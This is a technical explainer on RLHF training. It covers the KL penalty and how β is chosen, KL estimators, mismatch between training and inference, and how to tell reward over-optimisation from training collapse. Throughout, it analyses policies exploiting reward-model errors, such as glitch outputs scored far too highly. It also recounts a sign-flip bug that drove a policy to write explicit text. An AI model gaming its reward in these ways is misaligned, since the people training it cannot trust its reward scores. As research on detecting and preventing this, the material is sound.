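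The clearest test appears in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which compared vLLM with a sampling program whose probabilities matched the training program's exactly. The runs used mathematics problems and differed only in whether the probabilities matched. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward reached 0.574 but began to fall after step 280 and ended at 0.255. With the matching program, it reached 0.753.

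PPO's clip doesn't prevent this problem. Many systems recompute the old probabilities in $\rho$ with the training program, so both probabilities in the ratio come from the same program and the ratio doesn't reflect the gap. In a GRPO run of this kind, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while the measured KL divergence between successive policies stayed almost flat. Using the probabilities recorded by vLLM didn't solve the problem either. In a small check, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantages.

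Yao and colleagues' remedy multiplies each token's contribution by its training probability divided by its sampling probability, up to a cap. Without the cap, a token with a training probability of 0.5 and a sampling probability of 0.001 would count 500 times. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that such extreme ratios are especially common in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. Yu, Zhao and colleagues proposed a cap that tightens as the policy becomes more confident in a token, and it outperformed the existing corrections they tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

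Outdated parameters can widen the gap when sampling continues during an update. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this lag, which grows with the size of the update, from rounding differences, which stay roughly constant. So a smaller learning rate reduces the lag but does little about the rounding differences.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with checkable answers. There was no learned reward model to exploit, so it is good evidence of true training collapse. RLHF systems that combine the same programs face the same mismatch, but it is unclear how many failed RLHF runs the mismatch explains.

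### Telling the two failures apart

Degenerate text can come from a faulty reward model as well as from a broken optimiser. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and produced strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Both runs earned higher rewards than the others, even after the KL penalty, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing, so the fault probably lay with the reward model.

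Developers therefore need a judge that was not used in training, either a person or a different model. They also need to track entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. The patterns below are typical, but a run can show both failures. For example, over-optimisation can lead the policy to produce text for which the reward model's scores are mostly noise.

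| What to check | Over-optimisation | Training collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score | Keeps rising | Falls, either suddenly or over hundreds of steps |
| KL from the reference model | Climbs steadily | Often jumps when the text breaks, but may give little early warning |
| Length | Often drifts upwards | Erratic, or stuck at the length limit |
| Entropy | Often falls as stock phrases take over | Often shoots up, but can fall to near zero if the policy repeats itself |
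| Independent judge | Ratings fall while the reward rises | Ratings fall along with the reward |
| Reading samples | The same template, padding or odd style across many prompts | Word salad, endless repetition or answers that never finish |
| First remedy | Return to the saved model that the judge rated highest, then improve the reward model or strengthen the KL penalty | Return to a saved model from before the decline, check end-of-text handling and compare the two programs' probabilities, then try smaller updates |

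## What does the KL penalty do, and how is its coefficient chosen?

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation. In an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward. A policy trained without the penalty wrote continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". The researchers used the penalty to preserve variety, to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are valid and, in tasks where labellers judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

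### The ideal policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows what a given β asks for. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where the sums run over all possible answers $y$. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

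The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1 across all answers. Dividing each by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. The ideal policy's probability for each answer is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A large β leaves the reference probabilities almost unchanged, while a small β magnifies the effect of every difference in reward.

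### A glitch with one chance in ten thousand

Suppose the reference model can give three answers to a prompt. The plain answer is by far the most common. The good answer is better but less common, and the glitch is nonsense that the reward model scores far too highly.

| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Ideal policy, β = 2 | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
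| Plain | 90% | 0 | 84.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% |
| Good | 9.99% | 1 | 15.4% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| Glitch | 0.01% | 8 | 0.5% | 20.3% | 99.8% |

Developers lower β to get more of the good answer. Without the glitch, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 would raise the good answer's share from 15% to 45%. But an answer's weight depends exponentially on its reward divided by β, so the same change multiplies the good answer's weight by about 4.5 and the glitch's by about 163,000.

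Most of the damage happens within a narrow range of β. The glitch makes up less than half of the ideal policy's answers at β = 1, but 87% at β = 0.7. A developer who has safely lowered β several times can therefore ruin the next run by lowering it by a similar amount.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears in the solution. Doubling every score at β = 1 gives the same ideal policy as halving β to 0.5. (Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ideal policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.) Ziegler and colleagues therefore normalised their reward model so that its scores for the original model's answers had mean 0 and variance 1.

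Normalising the scores makes values of β easier to compare, but it doesn't limit outliers. In the example, the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.31 under the reference model, because the glitch is rare. Normalising them multiplies every difference by about 3.2 and leaves the glitch about 25 standard deviations above the average. With the normalised scores, even β = 2 gives the glitch a share of 97%. The safety of a given β depends heavily on the size and frequency of the reward model's largest errors.

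PPO moves toward the ideal policy gradually. It can reinforce the glitch only after sampling it, and a batch of 512 answers to this prompt has only about a 5% chance of containing it. A run can therefore look healthy for a while even if its ideal policy writes almost nothing but glitches. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap between PPO and the ideal policy in a small experiment where they knew the reward function exactly. After 2 million continuations, their policies earned clearly less reward than the ideal policy at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

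### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for the ideal policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the weight of new evidence and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the ideal policy as the updated belief. In this view, β sets how strongly a score counts as evidence. At β = 1, a score of 8 multiplies the glitch's odds against the plain answer by about 3,000, which is far too much for a score that may be a mistake.

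Korbak and colleagues also argue that the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward model. Without the penalty, the best policy for a prompt always gives the highest-scoring answer, because any probability on other answers lowers the average reward. They call this distribution collapse. The answer may be very good, but the policy has lost the reference model's variety and any measure of its own uncertainty. With the penalty, the best policy still gives some probability to every answer the reference model could write.

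The Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. If the reward model overrates nonsense, the target itself is bad, which leads to over-optimisation. In training collapse, the optimiser fails to reach the target, which may itself be good. The theory doesn't give a value for β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on such settings.

### Estimating KL from samples

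Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so training software estimates it from the tokens that the policy actually wrote. Let $u$ be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. There are three common estimators:

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

$K_1$ is the logarithm used in the usual per-token penalty. To compare the three, suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B. The true KL divergence is 0.511.

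| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 1.609 | −0.588 | 0.511 |
| $K_2$ | 1.295 | 0.173 | 0.734 |
| $K_3$ | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.511 |

$K_1$ and $K_3$ are right on average, and $K_2$ is too high. $K_1$ is negative for token B because the policy makes B less likely than the reference model does. These negative values are necessary for a correct average, but they make the estimate noisy. $K_3$ is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it.

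### In the reward or in the loss

A correct estimate of the KL divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction, depending on where it is used in training. PPO for RLHF traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. GRPO popularised adding the penalty to the training loss instead, which means differentiating the estimate directly.

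With $K_1$ in the loss, the reference model's probability for the token is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient. Only the gradient of the policy's own log-probability remains, and that averages to zero over the policy's samples. $K_1$ therefore adds noise but does not, on average, pull the policy towards the reference model.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that when the other two estimators are used in the loss, $K_2$ has the right gradient for each token even though its value is wrong, while $K_3$ has the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $K_3$ with the gradient of $K_2$. It also points out that the gradient of $K_2$ becomes biased when the samples come from an older version of the policy.

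Putting $K_3$ in the reward can also penalize the policy for moving back towards the reference model. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001, the reference model gives it 0.1, and the policy happens to choose it. $K_1$ is then about −6.9, which acts as a bonus, but $K_3$ is about 992, so at β = 0.05 the policy loses almost 50 points of reward.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these choices by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They used values of β from 0.05 to 1 and drew every sample from the current policy.

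| Arrangement | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best test results |
| $K_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| $K_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $K_3$ in the loss | That of the opposite KL | Stable, but with weaker test results |

The traditional RLHF arrangement, $K_1$ in the reward, performed best. At β = 0.05, its average advantage over $K_3$ in the loss was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for the Qwen model, and about 16% and 4% for the Llama model. These are relative gains on tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, so they may not carry over to chat. The gradient errors will carry over, because they follow from the formulas regardless of the reward.

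### When the estimated KL turns negative

A true KL divergence can't be negative. An estimate based on $K_1$ may dip slightly below zero by chance, especially early in training, but a clearly negative average over many batches means something is wrong.

One cause is using $K_1$ in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested this on diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of from left to right. With $K_1$, the estimated KL dropped sharply below zero and the gradients grew out of control, while a run with $K_2$ stayed smooth.

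Truncated sampling can have a similar effect even when the penalty is in the reward. Text generators often draw only from the most probable tokens, which makes the output look cleaner. But $K_1$ averages to the KL divergence only if the tokens are drawn from the policy's full distribution.

Suppose the reference model gives "boil" a probability of 0.6, "heat" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 in total. The policy has drifted and gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, without changing the proportions among the other tokens. The true KL divergence is 0.31, because the policy now gives four times as much probability to the other tokens. If the software samples only from the top two tokens, $K_1$ is −0.41 every time, because "boil" and "heat" are both two-thirds as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

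Over 200 such tokens with β at 0.1, a penalty that should have subtracted 6.2 points adds 8.1 instead. If the share of unlikely tokens rises to 0.5, the bonus grows to 11.8 points. PPO then reinforces the earlier tokens that led to such positions. Samples drawn during training can still look fine, because the software discards the tokens that would show the drift.

A minimum length can create an even larger bonus. Suppose the software blocks the end-of-text token until an answer has 50 tokens, but the policy has finished after 30. The policy then puts almost all its probability on the blocked token, and the software has to draw from the others. It might draw a token with a probability of 0.0001 under the policy and 0.01 under the reference model, which makes $K_1$ about −4.6. With β at 0.1, twenty such tokens add 9.2 points to the reward, more than many reward models would give for a good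 answer. The policy can therefore gain reward by finishing early and having the answer padded with tokens it would almost never have chosen.

Switching to $K_3$ hides the problem without fixing it. For "boil" and "heat" it gives 0.09, which looks like a normal KL value but is less than a third of the true value. It is safer to sample from the full distribution during training and to use the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the choices are) for both models. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a lower temperature for better text, so they built it into the original model before training. The policy started from this modified model, and the penalty compared the policy with it, so both had the same temperature built in.

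Samples from older policies also distort the estimate. Shah and colleagues note that none of their four arrangements gives a correct gradient in that case.

### Adjusting β during a run

Even with a good estimate, a fixed β doesn't fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

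$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the measured KL is 9, β falls by 1%. The researchers used targets of 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones.

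The controller is designed to raise β by at most 2% per update, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. A glitch may spread through the policy's answers faster than that.

A target KL also limits how far the policy moves but not which outputs it moves toward. In the three-answer example, a policy that always writes the glitch has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats. With a target of 10, the controller would keep lowering β and end up encouraging the glitch. If truncated sampling makes the estimated KL too low, the controller will also weaken the penalty when it should strengthen it.

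### Two searches for a good β

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rate answers from InstructGPT policies trained with different values of the KL coefficient β. Values of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and values around 0.01 and 0.02 gave the best. The policies were also trained on ordinary pretraining text, but they still needed the KL penalty.

The penalty couldn't replace the pretraining text either. In another set of runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues left that text out and raised β as high as 2, a hundred times their default. The policy still did worse on two reading-comprehension tests than it had before RLHF, and the reward dropped significantly. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, so it does little to preserve skills those prompts don't use.

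The other search focused on the alignment tax, the abilities that a model loses during RLHF. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a smaller β gave a higher final reward. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. The pattern held across more than 20 runs. But the reward was the reward model's own score, which is bound to favour a weak penalty until the policy collapses. The InstructGPT search is better evidence about quality because people judged the answers.

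Even with the penalty, some of Lin and colleagues' runs failed. The policy suddenly began refusing prompts or stopping mid-sentence. Answers became shorter, the reward dropped sharply, and the value model's loss jumped just before or at the same time. Because the reward fell, this was training collapse. The collapse was worse at low β, so the penalty was probably helping to stabilise the optimiser as well as limiting exploitation of the reward model.

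Changing the value model's learning rate did not significantly improve the results. The researchers then saved the policy at every iteration and, after a collapse, restarted from the version three iterations before the failure. They reset the value model and trained it alone for one iteration before the policy resumed learning. The restarted runs still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations, but by then they had reached a much higher reward.

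A larger β also preserved some abilities that the model would otherwise have lost. Averaging the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF worked much better, preserving more of those abilities at the same reward.

### Why a good value of β doesn't transfer

Published values of β differ widely, and they belong to different reward scales, tasks and training methods.

| Study | Task | Reward | β |
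|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | News summaries | Learned, normalised | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Learned, normalised | 0.03 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions | Learned | Best at about 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Lin and colleagues | Helpful and harmless answers | Learned | Highest reward at 0.05 |
| Shah and colleagues | Mathematics | Answer check | 0.05 to 1 tested, with lower values better |
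| Shah and colleagues | Number puzzles, using samples from older policies | Answer check | 0.005 |

The scale of the reward is the most obvious difference, because it determines how strongly a given β restrains the policy.

The length of an answer also affects its penalty, because the penalty adds up over tokens while the reward model gives one score per answer. If a policy differs from the reference model by 0.1 nats per token, a 50-token summary has a KL of 5 nats and a 1,000-token answer has a KL of 100 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty subtracts 0.1 points from the summary's reward and 2 points from the long answer's.

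The right value of β also depends on the training schedule. At β = 0.02, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for moving 50 nats, several times as far as the final Reddit summarisation policies of 2020 moved from their supervised model. InstructGPT's good results at this setting probably depended on stopping early as well as on the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer. The learning rate also mattered, since every run without the pretraining text diverged at rates above about 0.000008.

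The 2025 values come from tasks where a program checks the answer. Such a check is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so a weak penalty is less risky, and some recent methods drop the penalty entirely. But a penalty can still make training more stable. In the number puzzles, training on samples from older policies was unstable without one, and Shah and colleagues stabilised it with a β of just 0.005, using either $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss.

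Developers therefore have to retune β whenever they change the reward model, the typical answer length, the estimator or the training schedule. Retuning requires human ratings or an independent judge.

### Fluent text with the opposite purpose

An accident during the work of Ziegler and colleagues shows what the penalty can preserve. A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for the penalty, so the policy was maximising

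$$-\big(r + \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) = -r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language, while the reward pushed it towards whatever people had rated worst. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

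The KL penalty kept the policy's text fluent but didn't keep the policy working toward its intended goal. The reference model could already write explicit text fluently, so the policy could produce it without becoming incoherent. A check for incoherent or repetitive output would have missed the problem.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the result only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller who saw such text halt the training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any factory worker stop the production line.

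## When does the KL penalty fail to protect?

A developer can estimate the KL divergence correctly, tune β carefully and still end up with a bad policy, because some harmful changes increase the policy's KL divergence from the reference model only slightly.

### Rare, large errors are cheap to exploit

Suppose the reference model writes a certain piece of nonsense one time in a million. The reward model scores it at 100, while ordinary answers average about 0. If the policy raises the nonsense to 1% of its answers and otherwise writes as before, the KL divergence is

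$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

The average reward rises by about 1 point, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts less than 0.01. β would have to be about 11 to keep the nonsense down to 1%, according to the formula for the ideal policy. At that β, an ordinary answer that deserves one extra point becomes only about 10% more likely relative to the rest.

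Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that for some reward distributions there is no limit to how cheap this can get. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that an answer from the reference model scores above $x$. The scores are heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

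which means that very high scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. In that case, for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence.

The proof moves a total probability of $c/x$ onto outputs that score above $x$. This adds about $c$ to the average reward, however large $x$ is. The resulting KL divergence is at most about $(c/x)\log(1/\bar F(x))$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $x$, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows.

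The table shows this for $c = 1$, so each row adds about 1 point to the average reward. In the heavy-tailed case the chance of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, and in the light-tailed case it is $e^{-x}$.

| Score of the rare outputs | Share of answers | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

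Almost all of such a policy's answers are unchanged, so it is no better than the reference model despite its huge average reward.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that PPO would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which would allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about holding the KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller did. Under a fixed limit, the policy has to divide its KL between writing better answers and making its rare exploits more extreme, and with a heavy tail the exploits raise the reward more.

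### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

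Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method built for attacking language models. The best string scored only 2.24, and the Llama model would almost never write it. A policy that used it for 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain 0.02 to 0.03 points of reward. That is over 160 times the KL divergence in the one-in-a-million example, with a small fraction of the reward gain.

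The search therefore found little sign of heavy tails in these two models, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. Light tails in the scores suggest light tails in the errors but don't prove them.

The KL penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Yet over-optimisation happens in practice, and they suspect this is because the errors depend on quality. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. Those errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 6, mediocre ones with large positive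 errors outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one.

The heavy-tail theorem is best read as a warning about rewards that developers might use in the future. Today's reward models can fail without heavy tails, as the glitch example showed.

### Does the penalty do more than stop a run early?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty across PPO runs while keeping the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised run but about the same gold reward. Their gold reward also levelled off sooner, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

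InstructGPT's poor results at β = 0 don't contradict this. Ouyang and colleagues trained for a fixed number of episodes, so a run without a penalty could have continued past its best point. A penalty would still be useful in that case, because developers wouldn't have to stop training at the right moment, but it wouldn't improve the model's peak performance.

Lin and colleagues' runs are harder to explain if the KL penalty only acts like early stopping. With β below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching the reward achieved at β = 0.05, so stopping earlier would not have matched it. However, this was training collapse rather than over-optimisation. The penalty may do more than early stopping when the optimiser is unstable, but little more when the optimiser is stable and the problem lies in the reward model.

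Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

### Distance from the reference model is not harm

The KL penalty can be larger for correcting an error than for adding padding. Suppose the reference model ends one answer in five with a paragraph of generic advice. A policy that always adds the paragraph, in the reference model's own style, has a KL divergence of $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ nats, however long the paragraph is. Suppose also that the reference model gives the correct dose of a medicine only one time in a thousand. A policy that always gives the correct dose has a divergence of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, more than four times as much, although it may have changed only one token.

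Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour substantially and increase the divergence only slightly. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, they saw optimised policies write very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones.

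A tighter KL limit can even make the policy rely relatively more on padding, because it first rules out the improvements that require moving far from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that policies with smaller KL budgets relied more on length. The study used methods without a separate reward model, so the size of the effect may differ under PPO.

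### A strong penalty blocks learning

The KL penalty treats a rare brilliant answer and a rare piece of nonsense alike. If the reference model writes a brilliant answer one time in a million and it deserves 5 extra points of reward, the ideal policy at β = 1 writes it only about 150 times in a million. Lowering β would make the brilliant answer more common, but it would boost an overrated piece of nonsense even more.

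*PrAg-PO* (2026) measured this trade-off in GRPO training on mathematics problems. Raising β to 0.04 delayed collapse but left accuracy substantially lower, which the paper attributes to the policy staying too close to the base model. The paper used the comparison to promote its own method, which trains on varied prompt templates.

A strong KL penalty does more harm when the base model is weak. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows in a theoretical model of path-finding that the penalty preserves varied solutions but lowers training accuracy. That variety can help a capable base model on new problems, but the penalty mostly prevents a weak one from improving.

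### The ideal policy can lack diversity

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy's answers varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalised objective often has a solution with little variety, so even a perfect optimiser would produce mode collapse, meaning that the policy concentrates on one kind of good answer. From the formula for the ideal policy, they compare the probabilities of any two answers:

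$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Collapse follows under either of two conditions:

- **The penalty is weak and the rewards differ.** With β at 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as an answer that was equally common before.
- **The rewards are equal but the reference probabilities are far apart.** The reward term is then zero. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, so does the ideal policy, whatever the value of β.

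When the answer that is less likely under the reference model has the higher reward, exactly one value of β, the weight on the KL penalty, makes the two answers equally likely. In one simulation, the rarer answer had a reward of 1.0 and the more common one 0.75, and the predicted value was β ≈ 0.132. The trained policy preferred the more common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. No single β can balance every pair of answers to every prompt.

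*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that no answer's probability falls to zero. This only appears to be the opposite conclusion, because a probability of $10^{-43}$ meets that condition but is of no practical use.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended with the model giving a single answer. In most of them that answer was 1, which the base model already preferred, but in some it was 2. The ideal policy would have kept the base model's preference for 1, so the objective alone can't explain the runs that ended on 2. Training itself must have added to the collapse.

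Other papers explain the collapse differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove, and proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts collapse at small β when the network can't represent the ideal policy. *ARMOR* (2026) found that a larger β sharply reduced the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, but that the divergence from the reference model to the policy fell much more slowly. The latter is large when the policy has stopped producing outputs the reference model would write, so the usual KL figure can look healthy even as the policy's outputs lose variety.

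GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy changes the rewards. It picks the most common good answer $z$ and gives every answer $y$ above a quality threshold the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big),$$

which makes all good answers equally likely in the ideal policy. On creative questions, a second reward model not used in training gave this method 1.45, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.17 for the untrained model, with standard errors of about 0.1. The gain over GRPO is therefore uncertain, and on one of the three measures of variety the method did slightly worse than GRPO. It also depends on the reward model being right about what counts as good. Any nonsense that scores above the threshold becomes as likely, in the ideal policy, as the best real answer.

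### What the alternatives change

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty as of 2026, while other restraints often appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

The table compares several alternatives on the plain, good and glitch answers from the discussion of β. These answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 8, and the reference model gave the glitch answer 0.01% of the time. To make the comparison fair, each method is tuned so that the good answer becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to the plain one.

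| Method | Plain | Good | Glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | 61.2% | 18.5% | 20.3% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 76.7% | 23.1% | 0.13% |
| KL penalty, rewards capped at 2 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.06% |
| KL penalty, reward squashed relative to the plain answer | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.07% |
| KL penalty, lowest score from several reward models, one of which gives the glitch 0 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.01% |

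All of them nearly eliminate the glitch. But if the third answer deserved its 8 points, the chi-squared penalty, the cap and the squashing would suppress it just as much.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared penalty replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the divergence

$$D_{\chi^2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2.$$

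Moving 1% of the probability onto the one-in-a-million output gives a chi-squared divergence of about 50 but a KL divergence of only 0.08. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then under the KL penalty alone, the ideal policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues combine both penalties, which lowers the limit to roughly $1 + R/\beta$. At $R/\beta = 10$, the limit is about 22,000 with the KL penalty alone and about 11 with both.

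The divergence also measures how far the reward model can be trusted. The reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most $\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}}$ times its root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. Suppose it gives the one-in-a-million output 100 when that output deserves 0, and scores every other output correctly. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is only 0.1, which would look excellent in a test. The multiplier is about 10, so the bound allows an average error of about 1 point on the policy's answers, which is also the actual error in this example.

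The drawback is a penalty that grows very quickly. The average probability ratio is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. The least-shifted final Reddit policy from 2020 had a KL of 14 nats, so its average ratio would be over a million. Developers would need a very small β, or would have to keep the policy much closer to the reference model. The best β also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

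### Bounded and baseline-corrected rewards

The heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply when each answer's reward is capped, because no score can grow without limit. But a cap doesn't make a small β safe. With rewards capped at 2 and β lowered to 0.1, the glitch in the table would make up about 96% of the ideal policy's answers.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, doesn't change the ideal policy by itself. The baseline matters when developers then apply σ, the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, to the difference. The reward becomes the predicted chance that people prefer the new answer to the baseline. An answer 4 points above the baseline gets a reward of 0.98 and one 8 points above gets 0.9997, so extreme scores add little reward.

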